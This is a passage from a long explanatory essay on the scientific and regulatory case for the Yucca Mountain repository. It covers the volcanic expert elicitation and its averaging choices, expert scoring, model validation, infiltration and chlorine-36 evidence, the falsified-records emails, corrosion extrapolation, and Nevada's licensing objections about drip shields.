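| Mel Kuntz | US Geological Survey | 9.9 | 0.3 to 31 |
| Bruce Crowe | Los Alamos | 11 | 0.7 to 35 |
| Richard Carlson | Carnegie Institution | 14 | 1.0 to 45 |
| Richard Fisher | University of California (retired) | 18 | 3.4 to 41 |
| Michael Sheridan | State University of New York | 18 | 2.9 to 47 |
| William Hackett | WRH Associates | 30 | 5.6 to 78 |
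| George Thompson | Stanford University | 33 | 7.2 to 74 |
| All ten, weighted equally | | 15 | 0.5 to 49 |

The combined mean was 15 chances in a billion a year, or about one in 67 million. The department later raised it to 17 in a billion to allow for changes in the repository's layout.

Thompson's mean is about 20 times Duffield's, although both had the same data. Duffield relied heavily on the most recent eruptions and placed nearly all future ones in Crater Flat, the basin west of the mountain. Thompson allowed for as many undiscovered volcanic events as known ones, which could double the rate. Sheridan included the possibility that the Lathrop Wells eruption had not finished.

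Even so, disagreement between the experts accounts for only about a third of the total variance. The rest comes from each expert's stated uncertainty about his own estimate. The largest part of that, about 40%, comes from calculating a rate from so few eruptions, and more discussion could not have reduced it.

Some modelling choices could have changed the regulatory outcome. When Geomatrix repeated the calculation with each volcanic event as a point instead of a dike (a long sheet of rock), the mean fell from 15 to 5.7 chances in a billion, below the cut-off. Geomatrix was right to prefer the dike version because it is more realistic, but the result depended on how far a dike extends underground, which is hard to see from the surface.

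The estimates also applied only to the next 10,000 years. Some experts discussed whether volcanic activity might grow or fade over a million years, but Coppersmith and Perman report that the panel did not formally assess any period beyond 10,000 years. The department later applied the same annual rate to the whole million years.

### The 2008 update

In 1999 an airborne magnetic survey suggested that more volcanoes lay buried near the mountain than the panel had assumed. The department convened a new elicitation in 2004, then collected better magnetic data and drilled into some of the buried rock. According to *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* (2008), most of it was more than five million years old. The youngest buried group was about 3.9 million years old and lay 20 to 25 km south of the mountain. The investigators found no volcanoes of that age or younger to the east, which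 limited where experts could reasonably expect new ones.

The new 90% range was about 0.6 to 100 chances in a billion per year. The mean was slightly higher than before and the median slightly lower. The experts' combined distribution extended further in both directions because they had considered a wider range of models.

The mean hardly moved after years of new fieldwork, which is reassuring. But the top of the range roughly doubled, which suggests that the first panel was somewhat overconfident. Even with the new data, the experts depended on assumptions they could not check. In *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (PVHA-U) for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), one of them calls it a "critical assumption" of his model that future eruptions will favour the Amargosa trough, a geological depression that contains Yucca Mountain. The report is dated September 2008, three months after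 the department filed its application using the 1996 estimate.

### How the method of averaging can decide the outcome

Suppose three experts estimate the chance of an intrusion at 1 in 10 billion, 1 in 1 billion and 1 in 10 million a year. In chances per billion, these are 0.1, 1 and 100. The arithmetic mean is

(0.1 + 1 + 100) / 3 ≈ 34,

or about 3.4 in 100 million. That is above the cut-off, so the applicant has to include volcanoes. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product:

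(0.1 × 1 × 100)^(1/3) ≈ 2.2,

or about 2 in a billion. That is below the cut-off, so the applicant may leave volcanoes out. The experts have not changed their minds about anything.

The arithmetic mean is easier to justify because it is the probability of the event if each of the three estimates is equally likely to be right. The geometric mean gives a typical order of magnitude, and a single high estimate affects it much less. This is an advantage if the high estimate is a mistake, but the expert who gave it may be the one who has noticed the danger.

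Geomatrix used the arithmetic mean of the ten experts' means. The geometric mean would have been about 11 in a billion, barely above the cut-off. Leaving out the two experts with the highest means would have lowered the arithmetic mean to just over 10 in a billion. With either change, the result would still have supported the panel's decision to include volcanoes, though only narrowly.

The arithmetic mean is also much more sensitive to high estimates than to low ones. If an eleventh expert had put the chance at zero, the average would have fallen from 15 to about 13 in a billion. If the eleventh had said one in a million, it would have risen to about 104 in a billion. The result therefore depends heavily on who is on the panel, since one pessimist can raise it severalfold.

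Geomatrix tested how much the choice of experts mattered. It drew 1,000 imaginary panels of ten at random from the real panel, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculated the result each time. The results were stable, and Geomatrix concluded that repeating the whole process would not give a significantly different answer. That conclusion is persuasive only if the ten represented the range of qualified opinion, because resampling them cannot produce a view that none of them held. The organisers asked the panel whether it was representative and free of systematic bias, and the panel said yes, but its members were poorly placed to judge.

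Crowe's membership made almost no difference to the mean, which would still have been about 15 without his below-average estimate. The effect of having no scientists who worked with Nevada on the panel is harder to assess. They presented their models to the panel, and one of the project's reviewers met Ho and Smith to make sure that the organisers represented those models correctly, but none of the scientists who worked with Nevada contributed an estimate.

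### Earthquakes and the tail of a distribution

The department used a similar procedure for earthquakes. Six teams of three experts assessed the faults and the movement they might produce, and seven other experts estimated how strongly the ground would shake.

Their work exposed a weakness of extrapolating to very small probabilities. Two earthquakes of the same size at the same distance can shake a site quite differently, and seismologists usually describe this variation with a bell curve for the logarithm of the shaking. The curve has no upper limit. If each standard deviation doubles the shaking, then shaking three standard deviations above the middle is eight times as strong as typical, and at five it is 32 times as strong. An engineer designing an ordinary building can ignore such rare cases, but these cases dominate estimates of the shaking that has one chance in 100 million of occurring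 each year.

The calculation produced ground motions that seismologists thought physically implausible. The experts had given reasonable descriptions of ordinary earthquakes, but the calculation extrapolated from them far beyond anything the experts had observed. The department later reduced the ground motions, partly because such shaking would have cracked brittle rock inside the mountain, and the rock showed no sign of it. The department could make this correction because the rock happened to preserve evidence about extreme shaking.

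### The NRC's guidance

The NRC had used expert elicitation before but had no formal guidance on it. Its staff issued a draft in February 1996 and a final version, known as NUREG-1563, later that year. Coppersmith and Perman summarise the draft, which listed conditions under which a formal elicitation might be justified:

- Nobody can reasonably obtain the data or carry out the analysis.
- The uncertainties are large and matter to whether the repository complies.
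- More than one model fits the available data.
- Someone has to judge whether a simplifying assumption is cautious enough.

Volcanism at Yucca Mountain met most or all of these. The draft then set out nine steps, all of which the volcanic panel followed: define the objectives, choose the experts, break the problem into parts, distribute the basic information, train the experts, obtain their judgments, give them feedback, combine the judgments, and document everything.

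These steps guard against several known failures. Experts who have not seen the data may guess, and those who have never considered a rival theory may be too sure of their own. A regulator also cannot question reasoning that nobody wrote down. But a panel can follow every step and still be wrong. The guidance let the NRC check how the department had obtained a probability, which is easier than checking whether the probability is accurate.

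### Scoring the experts

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a way of testing accuracy more directly. Each expert answers questions from the field, and the organisers already know the answers or will soon learn them. For each quantity, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If these are well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below the 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the 95th.

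The method measures how far an expert departs from this pattern:

I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄).

Here each s is the share of true values that fell in one of the four intervals, and each p is the expected share (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05). With N questions, 2N × I approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

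With 20 questions, an ideal expert would have 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in the four intervals, so I would be zero and the score 1. If another expert's ranges are too narrow and five true values fall in each interval, I is 0.51, 2N × I is about 20, and the score is about 0.00014. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, so that nobody can get a high weight by giving enormous ranges. Experts with very low calibration scores receive no weight.

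Geomatrix weighted the experts equally instead of using such scores. It tried to make equal weights fair by giving everyone the same data, training and feedback, and the experts agreed that equal weighting was appropriate. Scoring could have changed the result. The mean would have been about 4 in a billion if most of the weight had gone to Duffield, McBirney and Walker, and about 32 in a billion if it had gone to Thompson and Hackett. At the lower figure, volcanoes could have dropped out of the assessment.

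Suitable questions for scoring experts are hard to find, because a forecast for the next million years can't be checked in time. Directly testing a rate of one in 100 million a year would require watching about 100 similar mountains for a million years each, and even then the expected number of events would be one.

Organisers can still ask about related quantities. Before the department drilled into the buried volcanoes, for instance, they could have asked each expert to estimate the age of the rock, then scored the estimates against the laboratory results. This would have revealed who was overconfident about local geology. It would have been weaker evidence about who could best judge a one-in-a-billion event, because an expert may be good at dating old lava and poor at predicting where the next eruption will be. However, equal weighting assumes that the experts are equally skilled, and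 Geomatrix did not test that assumption either.

### The dispute over relying on judgment

In the early 1990s, before the volcanic panel met, the philosopher of science Kristin Shrader-Frechette criticised the department's use of expert judgment. She argued that experts who go beyond their data are as prone to overconfidence as other people, and that their estimates contain value judgments that look like technical findings. She also objected to treating a lack of evidence that a site is unsafe as evidence that it is safe. She thought the right answer to some questions was that nobody knew enough to decide.

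The organisers of the elicitation partly addressed this by training the experts to avoid overconfidence and publishing their individual disagreements along with the average. But the elicitation could not produce the answer "nobody knows", because every expert had to supply probabilities, however thin the evidence was. The method turned an expert's doubts into a wider range, but the final calculation used the mean, which can be the same for an expert who is deeply unsure as for one who is confident.

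Smith, one of Nevada's scientific advisers, argued that eruptions in the region come in bursts and share a source in unusually hot rock deep underground. If he is right, the quiet of recent millennia is weak evidence about when the next burst will come, and geologists should take account of more active volcanic fields farther away. The lack of intrusions in the mountain over ten million years would also be less reassuring, because a low average rate can include short periods of high risk.

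The panel considered these ideas. Three of the ten experts gave some weight to models in which the rate of eruptions changes over time, and together those models gave almost the same answer as a constant rate. Fisher included the Lunar Crater volcanic field in central Nevada as part of a larger region, which raised his estimate. But each expert was free to give such ideas a small weight, and no observation could show that it was too small.

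The best defence of elicitation is that the alternative also relies on judgment. Maps and rock ages do not contain a probability, so someone has to interpret them. Coppersmith and Perman describe expert judgment as the process by which people evaluate and interpret data, not as a "substitute" for it. If the department had used one team's model instead of a panel, that team would have had to make the same choices about buried volcanoes and the length of dikes, with less debate and probably a less complete record. According to Coppersmith, nuclear facilities across the United States and in several other countries have since used the same general method.

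Relying on the panel's judgment for Yucca Mountain can also be defended on practical grounds, because the repository would probably have met the dose limits even if the panel had been badly wrong. Some researchers put the chance of an intrusion as high as one in a million a year, almost 60 times the department's figure. Multiplying the volcanic part of the department's results by that factor gives a mean dose of roughly 4 mrem in year 10,000 and 60 mrem in year one million, still below the limits of 15 and 100. This calculation assumes that the department's model of what happens after an intrusion is correct. In 2005, according to the Las Vegas Sun, Hinze's panel thought an intrusion very unlikely but said that scientists did not understand its effects well enough.

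## Whether a model of the far future can be validated

Even if the specialists' probabilities were right, the department still needed evidence that its models described the real mountain. Scientists normally get such evidence by validation, checking a model's predictions against what actually happens. The predictions that mattered most at Yucca Mountain were radiation doses hundreds of thousands of years ahead, which nobody could check. In the early 1990s several researchers argued that nobody can validate even a short-term groundwater model.

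### The argument against validation

Hydrologists usually know the water levels in an area fairly well, because they can measure them in wells. They know much less about how easily water moves through the rock between the wells, so they calibrate the model by adjusting its rock properties until the calculated water levels match the measured ones.

A good match does not show that the properties are right. Groundwater generally follows Darcy's law,

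q = K × i,

where q is the flow through each square metre of rock, i is the slope of the water table and K is the conductivity, a measure of how easily water passes through the rock. Suppose the slope is 1 in 100. With a conductivity of 1 metre a day, it takes a flow of 0.01 metres a day to produce that slope. With ten times the conductivity, it takes ten times the flow. If the hydrologist has measured only the slope, both models fit perfectly, but in the second one contamination reaches the well ten times sooner.

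Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, drew a similar conclusion from an aquifer in South Dakota, salt beds in New Mexico and a valley in California. They regarded a model as a scientific hypothesis, which tests can refute but never prove. They still thought testing worthwhile because it leads to better models, but wanted hydrologists to stop using the words "validation" and "verification". Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993), in *Ground-water models*, added that calling a model valid misleads the public, whatever caveats the modellers attach. In the U.S. Geological Survey's *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993), the office's acting chief told modellers to use more modest terms, such as "history matching", but conceded that this would not change how much confidence a model deserved.

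*Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues on logical grounds that such models cannot be validated. In a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, everything that matters is specified, but a mountain is an open system, and something the modeller left out can always affect the result. Modellers never have complete data, and they often measure small pieces of rock and apply the results to blocks many metres across. A failed prediction shows that something is wrong with the model or its inputs. Concluding that a model is true because its prediction came true is a fallacy, like concluding from a wet street that it must have rained, because two errors in the model may have cancelled out.

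Oreskes and colleagues accepted that observations can confirm a model by degrees. The more numerous and varied the tests it passes, the more likely its basic picture is sound. They objected to stronger claims, such as the department's 1986 definition of validation, which required that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". They also criticised a Sandia plan for testing the repository models because its first step, developing a strategy for demonstrating compliance, presupposed a favourable result.

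Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge that the logical argument, that a model cannot be proved true, applies to every scientific hypothesis. Nobody can prove a model of a bridge either, yet people reasonably drive across bridges, because engineers have built thousands of them and learned from the ones that collapsed. The track record of groundwater models is therefore more informative than the logical argument. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five cases in which hydrologists went back years later to compare a model's predictions with what had happened. None of the models had predicted accurately. They report that when such predictions fail, it is usually because the modellers misunderstood the system or did not anticipate an important change in conditions.

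The reviewers had only five cases, and they asked whether the predictions were accurate, whereas the NRC had to ask whether the dose would stay below a limit. The department's highest mean dose was 2 mrem a year against a limit of 100, so the repository would still comply if that estimate were 50 times too low. But the department's calculated peak had fallen by a factor of 75 between 2002 and 2008, so a 50-fold error was possible.

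### How often the basic picture is wrong

A conceptual model is the basic picture behind a calculation, such as whether water moves through the pores of the rock or through its cracks. In *From Models to Performance Assessment*, Bredehoeft (2003) warned that a modeller can often adequately calibrate a model based on the wrong picture. In *The conceptualization model problem*, Bredehoeft (2005) defined a "surprise" as new data that invalidate the prevailing picture, and estimated that surprises occur in 20–30% of model analyses.

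If a calculation relied on five independent models and each had a 25% chance of a surprise, the chance of at least one surprise would be 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. The department linked far more than five models, but they were not independent, and many surprises would hardly affect the radiation dose.

The percentage is rough, and Bredehoeft described his data as limited. Surprises emerge only if someone keeps collecting data after building the model, so wrong pictures may be more common than he found. They may also be less common, because hydrologists may be more likely to write about a model that failed. He did not think the problem made models useless. He advised collecting as many different kinds of data as possible and being ready to change the picture.

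The French hydrologist Ghislain de Marsily and his colleagues defended validation in 1992. *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* (Andréassian, 2023) recounts their argument that groundwater models depend on Darcy's law and the conservation of mass, which nobody seriously disputes. The shape and properties of the rock are uncertain, but a modeller can test assumptions about them by calibrating the model on some of the data and then predicting the rest. A successful prediction increases confidence but doesn't provide certainty. Konikow and Bredehoeft agreed that it was useful to compare old predictions with later events, so much of the remaining disagreement was about the word "validation".

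Another hydrologist, Vit Klemeš, had proposed a harder test: calibrate the model on dry years, then use it to predict wet ones. That test would suit Yucca Mountain, where the climate will probably become wetter. But the department could measure the flow of water only in today's climate, and had to infer the effect of a wetter climate from indirect evidence.

Andréassian recommends judging a model's explanations separately from its predictions, because a model can predict well for the wrong reasons. Nobody can check a prediction of the radiation dose in year 500,000. The department therefore had to argue that its explanations were sound and support them with predictions over much shorter periods. This was difficult, as the history of its water models shows.

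### How much water enters the mountain

Infiltration is the water that soaks below the roots of plants and into the rock. Flint, Flint and colleagues, in *Development of the Conceptual Model of Unsaturated Zone Hydrology at Yucca Mountain*, describe how ideas about it changed. The first detailed estimate, in 1983, assumed that 200 mm of rain and snow fell each year and that 3% of it entered the mountain. Others followed:

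| Date | Infiltration (mm a year) |
|---|---|
| 1983 | 6 |
| 1983, a second estimate | 3.8 |
| 1984 | 0 to 4.5 |
| 1990, trial performance assessment | 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 |
| About 2000 | About 5 on average, up to 20 near the crest |

In the 1990 trial, *PACE-90 water and solute transport calculations*, significant amounts of radioactive material reached the water table within 100,000 years at the highest rate tested. Very little reached it within 10,000 years, or at rates below 0.1 mm a year. The later average rate was ten times the highest rate in the trial and 500 times the lowest.

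The change also affected the route the water takes. Where gravity alone pulls water straight down, the slope in Darcy's law is 1, so the maximum flow through the pores equals the rock's conductivity. At a small fraction of a millimetre a year, all the water fits into the pores and moves extremely slowly. At several millimetres a year, the pores of the welded tuff cannot carry it all, and the rest must run down the cracks. The early modellers had also expected a softer layer above the repository to divert much of the water sideways, but the mechanism they relied on does not work at higher rates. Darcy's law was never in doubt, yet the same accepted physics gave a very different answer once the assumptions about the site changed. This limits the reassurance de Marsily's defence can offer about a particular site.

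Flint and colleagues thought the simple picture of 1983 was perhaps closer to the view in 2000 than anything in between. If so, specialists had spent years refining models that were further from the truth than the one they started with. They collected more data, as Bredehoeft recommended, and corrected the mistake before the department applied for a licence. But this took many boreholes and a tunnel, and nobody can know whether another decade of work would have changed the picture again.

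### Chlorine from nuclear weapons tests

The most disputed evidence of fast flow came from chlorine-36, a rare radioactive form of chlorine. Cosmic rays produce a little of it, and nuclear tests in the 1950s and early 1960s released far more into the atmosphere. Water with an unusually high share of chlorine-36 must therefore have left the surface after the tests began.

In the late 1990s, scientists from Los Alamos National Laboratory washed salt out of rock samples from the tunnel walls and measured the chlorine-36 in it. They treated more than 1,250 atoms of chlorine-36 per million billion chlorine atoms as a sign of fallout from nuclear weapons tests. According to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Chlorine-36 Validation Study at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2006), 37 of the 288 samples (13%) exceeded that ratio. A small amount of water had apparently travelled 200 to 300 metres down in about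 50 years, although the Department of Energy expected this to take thousands of years in most places.

The department asked the Survey to check the result. The Survey's team drilled 50 new boreholes through two of the areas where Los Alamos had found high ratios, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysed the samples. The first attempt failed because the method ground up the rock and released old chlorine from inside it, which diluted any fallout. For example, if half the chlorine comes from recent water with a ratio of 2,000 and half from old rock with a ratio of 50, the mixture has a ratio of 1,025 and looks old.

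With a gentler method, 34 samples from around one fault gave ratios of 137 to 615, far below the threshold. But when each laboratory tested core from a side tunnel near the same fault, Los Alamos again found high values:

| Laboratory | Samples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Livermore | 6 | 226 to 717 |
| Los Alamos | 7 | 1,016 to 8,558 |

The laboratories agreed when they processed salt solutions that the U.S. Geological Survey had prepared from the borehole samples, so the difference probably came from the samples or their preparation, including possible contamination, rather than from the measuring instruments.

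The teams also measured tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen spread by the weapons tests. The Survey counted water as recent if it had more than 2.0 tritium units, and Los Alamos if it had more than 1.4. Some samples exceeded both thresholds, which gave evidence of recent water that did not depend on chlorine. With its lower threshold, Los Alamos found recent water in more places.

The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, made a third study. Cizdziel (2006), in *Bomb-Pulse Chlorine-36 at the Proposed Yucca Mountain Repository Horizon*, reports that the team got implausibly high readings, could not find the cause and moved to another laboratory, where they had time to analyse only seven tunnel samples. One had a ratio of 1,590, above the threshold, and another from the same fault had 1,160. The project ended before they could repeat the measurements. They could not recheck the earlier work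 either, because previous teams had used up most of the samples and someone had sprayed chlorine bleach in a trailer that held others, which rodents had got into.

So the original finding was neither confirmed nor refuted. It may not have mattered much for the dose, because a little fast water in a few cracks would reach few waste packages. Department officials told the Las Vegas Sun that the design would compensate for fast flow. That is a reasonable precaution, but it makes the repository depend more on its metal parts. Three teams could not settle where water had gone in the previous 50 years, even in rock they could drill and sample, so the NRC had good reason to be cautious about a claim that covered a million years.

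### The emails

In March 2005 the Department of Energy disclosed a different problem with the infiltration work. Its *Statement From Secretary of Energy, Samuel Bodman* (2005) announced that employees of the Geological Survey might have falsified records of their computer models of infiltration and climate. Contractors had found emails suggesting this while preparing documents for the licence application. Physics Today quoted Bodman as saying that, in messages from 1998 to 2000, an employee indicated that he had made up documentation of his work. The Department of the Interior's *Yucca Mountain Project* linked the emails to data in two reports on infiltration.

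Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, suspected that the department had ordered the Survey's studies to contradict earlier findings it disliked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe of Possibly Fabricated Reports Stalls Nuclear Dump*. But the Survey's estimates of infiltration were much higher than those in the 1990 trial, so they did not make the site look especially dry.

Prosecutors brought no criminal charges. The Associated Press' *No Criminal Charges in Yucca E-Mail Controversy* reports that at least one supervisor had known about the emails around the time they were written, and that top managers did not see them until four months after the contractors found them in November 2004. GAO, Congress's auditor, had already raised concerns about the project's quality assurance in 2004, according to its *Quality Assurance at DOE's Planned Nuclear Waste Repository Needs Increased Management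 Attention* (2006).

Bodman promised to replace or supplement any deficient work, and the department had Sandia build a new infiltration model for the licence application. In March 2007 the U.S. Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, a panel of outside scientists who advise on the waste programme, held a session on the Survey's estimates and its response to the emails.

A regulator who cannot check a prediction against events has to rely on records of how the scientists made it, such as which data they used and which version of a program they ran. False records do not make an estimate of infiltration wrong, but they leave the regulator without that evidence for it. A new model was a better remedy than corrected paperwork because it tested the estimate without relying on the suspect records.

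### Five years of corrosion tests

The outer shell of the waste packages is made of Alloy 22, a mixture of nickel, chromium, molybdenum and other metals. A very thin film of oxide forms on its surface and protects the metal underneath. To find out how fast the alloy corrodes, the department's researchers kept small samples in hot, salty water for about five years and measured how much weight they lost. Applying the result to a million years means extrapolating to a period about 200,000 times as long as the test.

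If the shell is 25 mm thick and loses 7 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) a year, it would last about 3.6 million years. At about 3.6 times that rate, it would corrode through within the million-year compliance period. In five years at the original rate, it would lose 35 nanometres, or about 0.03 milligrams from each square centimetre, so even a trace of mineral deposit on a sample could distort the measurement.

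The calculation also assumes that the rate stays the same. An equally simple formula lets it rise very slowly, so that the loss after *t* years is 7*t*(1 + *t*/10,000) nanometres:

| Time (years) | Loss at a constant rate | Loss at a slowly rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 nanometres | 35.02 nanometres |
| 10,000 | 0.07 mm | 0.14 mm |
| 100,000 | 0.7 mm | 7.7 mm |
| 184,000 | 1.3 mm | 25 mm |

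After five years, the results of the two formulas differ by less than the width of an atom, so no five-year test could distinguish them. But under the second formula, the shell is gone before year 200,000.

Scientists have to choose between such formulas on chemical grounds. Alloys with a protective film usually corrode more slowly over time, so a constant rate should overstate the damage. This is a good argument as long as the film survives and the water stays within the range of conditions tested. It does not cover cracks in stressed metal or corrosion in narrow crevices, which the department had to assess separately. There are also no ancient samples to examine, because metallurgists invented this family of alloys in the twentieth century.

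### Ways to depend less on one prediction

The constant corrosion rate is a bounding assumption, meaning it errs on the pessimistic side. A reliable bound makes an accurate estimate less important. If scientists can show that the alloy never loses more than 70 nanometres a year, the shell in the example will last at least 360,000 years. But a bound can fail if the basic understanding behind it is wrong. For example, the highest infiltration rate in the 1990 trial was a tenth of the average that specialists later accepted.

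Geologists can also look for natural analogues, places where similar processes have gone on for a very long time. At Oklo in Gabon, a uranium deposit sustained nuclear chain reactions about two billion years ago and produced many of the elements found in spent fuel. Much of the plutonium stayed in or near the ore until it decayed, although most of the iodine escaped. This supports the department's expectation that iodine would move more easily than plutonium. However, the Oklo ore spent most of its history in wet rock with little oxygen, where uranium hardly dissolves, whereas air fills many of the cracks at Yucca Mountain.

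Peña Blanca in northern Mexico is a closer match, since its uranium lies in volcanic tuff above the water table in a dry climate. The original uranium mineral there resembles spent fuel, and much of it has reacted with oxygen and water to form other minerals, some of which have held uranium in place. The site helps predict how fuel would break down once a package had opened, but it contains no nickel alloy. Natural analogues are also a biased sample, because geologists find the deposits that survived, and one that dissolved completely may leave little to study. Oreskes and colleagues count analogues as partial confirmation, along with laboratory and field tests.

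Having several barriers also helps, but less so if the models of those barriers share a mistake. Suppose the corrosion model and the rock model each have a one in ten chance of being badly wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both models are wrong is one in 100. If both would be wrong for the same reason, such as much more water entering the mountain than expected, the chance could be as high as one in ten.

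Outside reviewers can spot bad reasoning and ask about neglected alternatives, but they cannot supply missing observations. The department could gather some through monitoring. If it left samples of the alloy in the tunnels for a century before closing the tunnels, it would have to extrapolate by a factor of 10,000 instead of 200,000. That is still enormous, but a hundred-year test is more likely to reveal a process that starts slowly, and the department could still repair or remove the packages while the tunnels are open.

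### Enough confidence for a decision

The NRC needed only enough confidence to decide whether to grant a licence, not a true forecast, and its standard of "reasonable expectation" requires no more. The ecologist Edward Rykiel, whom Andréassian quotes, defined a validated model as one acceptable for its intended use. De Marsily and his colleagues likewise said they would settle for "engineering confidence". On this view, an inaccurate model is good enough if no plausible error would change the decision. Refusing a licence also has risks, since the spent fuel then stays in pools and casks around the country.

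This answers the logical objection, because nobody needs to prove that the model is true. But someone still has to work out which errors are plausible. The department's range for the dose left out uncertainty about which models to use, and the history of the infiltration estimates shows how much that choice can matter. Oreskes and colleagues also point out that a model may be adequate for showing compliance with a regulation that is inadequate.

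The sociologist Lee Clarke is more dismissive of such exercises. He says organisations produce unworkable plans for huge disasters as symbols of control, and he calls these plans "fantasy documents". Healy (2005), also a sociologist, applied the idea to Yucca Mountain in *The Future Lasts a Long Time*, the day after the EPA proposed its million-year standard. He called it ridiculous to think anyone could design something to work for so long, though he accepted that the waste was real and that the government had to do something. One reader replied that planning helps engineers find the weak points in a facility. Another wanted a repository that people could inspect and improve, because engineers rarely get a new kind of structure right the first time.

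Clarke's description fits some of what the department produced. Predicting a dose of 2.0 mrem in year one million suggests far more control over the future than anyone has. But the department's scientists also replaced their model of how water moves and redesigned the waste packages, which they had little reason to do if the calculation was only for show. A better test is whether a bad result could have stopped the project, and that test never took place. When the department recommended the site in 2002, no limit applied to doses after 10,000 years. A limit did apply later, but the NRC never ruled on whether the repository met it.

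### The repository in New Mexico

One American repository, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, did get through the whole process. The Department of Energy built it in salt beds about 650 metres underground, for weapons waste contaminated with plutonium. Salt flows slowly under pressure and should eventually close around the drums. In May 1998 the EPA certified that the repository would meet the 10,000-year standard, and the first waste arrived in March 1999.

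Its models raised many of the same questions. A National Academies report listed alternative assumptions that the department should examine further, including changes in climate, leaks into shallower rock, and vertical fractures in the Culebra, a water-bearing layer above the salt.

The law requires the department to apply for recertification every five years until it closes the site. Each time, it updates the data and the calculation. For instance, it bases the rate of future drilling into the repository on recent drilling in the region, and it has had to raise that rate as oil and gas companies drilled more wells. Regular review gives the EPA a chance to respond to surprises while people can still reach the waste. But it cannot show whether the prediction for year 5,000 is correct, and each recertification relies on much the same kind of model as the last.

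In February 2014 a drum burst underground. Workers at Los Alamos had packed its nitrate salts with an organic, wheat-based cat litter, and the mixture reacted and heated up. A small amount of radioactive material escaped through the ventilation system, and more than 20 workers received low doses. The department buried no more waste there for almost three years.

The long-term model covers the period after closure, so the accident did not contradict it. But the drum contained a mixture that the repository's rules prohibited, and nobody noticed before the drum went underground. The 10,000-year calculation also depends on the department's records of what is in the drums.

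## The licence review since 2008 and why it never reached a verdict

The New Mexico repository got its certificate, but the application for Yucca Mountain is still undecided after more than 18 years. On 3 June 2008, the Department of Energy asked the NRC for permission to build the repository, and the NRC's staff accepted the application for review that September. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act gave the Commission three years to approve or reject it, or four if it explained the delay.

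In October 2008, the EPA issued its final limit for the period after 10,000 years. Nevada challenged the limit in court, and the NRC added it to its licensing rules in March 2009.

### Two tracks

The NRC examines an application like this one in two ways. Its engineers and scientists check the applicant's work and publish their conclusions in a Safety Evaluation Report. Separately, judges from the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a tribunal inside the NRC, hear objections from states, counties and others whom the repository would affect. The NRC staff is a party to the hearing, and the department has to prove its case on every disputed point. The commissioners who head the agency make the final decision after the staff review and the hearing are complete.

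By December 2008, 12 petitioners had submitted 318 objections, which lawyers call contentions, and 229 of them came from Nevada. According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2009), the department opposed every petition. The NRC's staff accepted that Nevada and two other petitioners could take part, but opposed 216 of the 239 contentions those three had submitted.

Three boards of three judges admitted 299 of the 318 contentions in May 2009. The NRC's *Atomic Safety & Licensing Board Admits Eight Parties, 299 Contentions* (2009) lists the parties as Nevada, California, several counties and the Nuclear Energy Institute. The next month the commissioners voted four to none to uphold the boards' decisions, though they rejected two of Nevada's contentions.

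The number 299 is a poor guide to how many faults the application had. Many of the contentions were nearly identical, and the judges expected to combine them. When the judges admitted a contention, they decided only that it deserved further consideration.

### Shields to install a century later

Some of Nevada's most important objections concerned the titanium drip shields above the waste packages. The department planned to install them about 100 years in the future, after all the waste was underground and just before it closed the repository. The State of Nevada (2011) argued that nobody had designed such a shield in detail, built a prototype or installed one. It therefore wanted the department to leave the shields out of the dose calculation, or at least to calculate the dose without them as well.

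The state also objected to the schedule, because the waste would already be in place if the shields turned out to be defective or if rock falls in the tunnels prevented workers from installing them. According to *Yucca project assailed* (2010), Nevada's lawyer Martin Malsch raised the more basic objection at a hearing in January 2010 that nobody could guarantee a future Congress would pay for the shields.

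The department would need the NRC's permission to close the repository, and the NRC could refuse until the shields were in place. It could also require the department to remove the waste. But Nevada pointed out that removing the waste would endanger workers immediately to protect people who might live thousands of years later. Nobody can know how officials a century from now would weigh those risks.

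The dispute matters only if the repository would break the limit without its shields. The department said it had not calculated the dose without them. In July 2009 Nevada told the NRC that it had found results of such a calculation in two of the department's documents from 2007. By Nevada's account, the mean dose without shields exceeded 15 mrem a year within the first 10,000 years. Those results came from an earlier version of the model, and the judges never heard evidence about them. Nevada asked the NRC's staff to make the department repeat the calculation with the current version. The staff replied that its review would include "careful consideration" of the state's points.

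A performance assessment could have included the chance that nobody installs the shields. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dose is 40 mrem a year without them and practically zero with them. A one-in-four chance that they are never installed gives a mean of 10 mrem, and the repository complies, but a one-in-two chance gives 20 mrem, and it fails. The department allowed for a few defective shields but not for a repository with none. Geologists cannot estimate this probability, because it depends on a government's decisions a century ahead. A century is close to the limit of how far ahead the Academy thought anyone could forecast society.

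### One barrier or several

Nevada also argued that the repository lacked the multiple barriers the law requires, because its safety depended decisively on the shields. In 2010 a board ruled that the department did not have to calculate the dose without shields to meet this requirement. It left open the factual question of whether the system was "wholly dependent on a single barrier".

Nevada argued that this ruling did not require anyone to assume the shields would exist. The state wrote that if the department had proposed an anti-gravity machine as a barrier, it would not have to calculate the dose without the machine, but opponents could still argue that nobody could build one.

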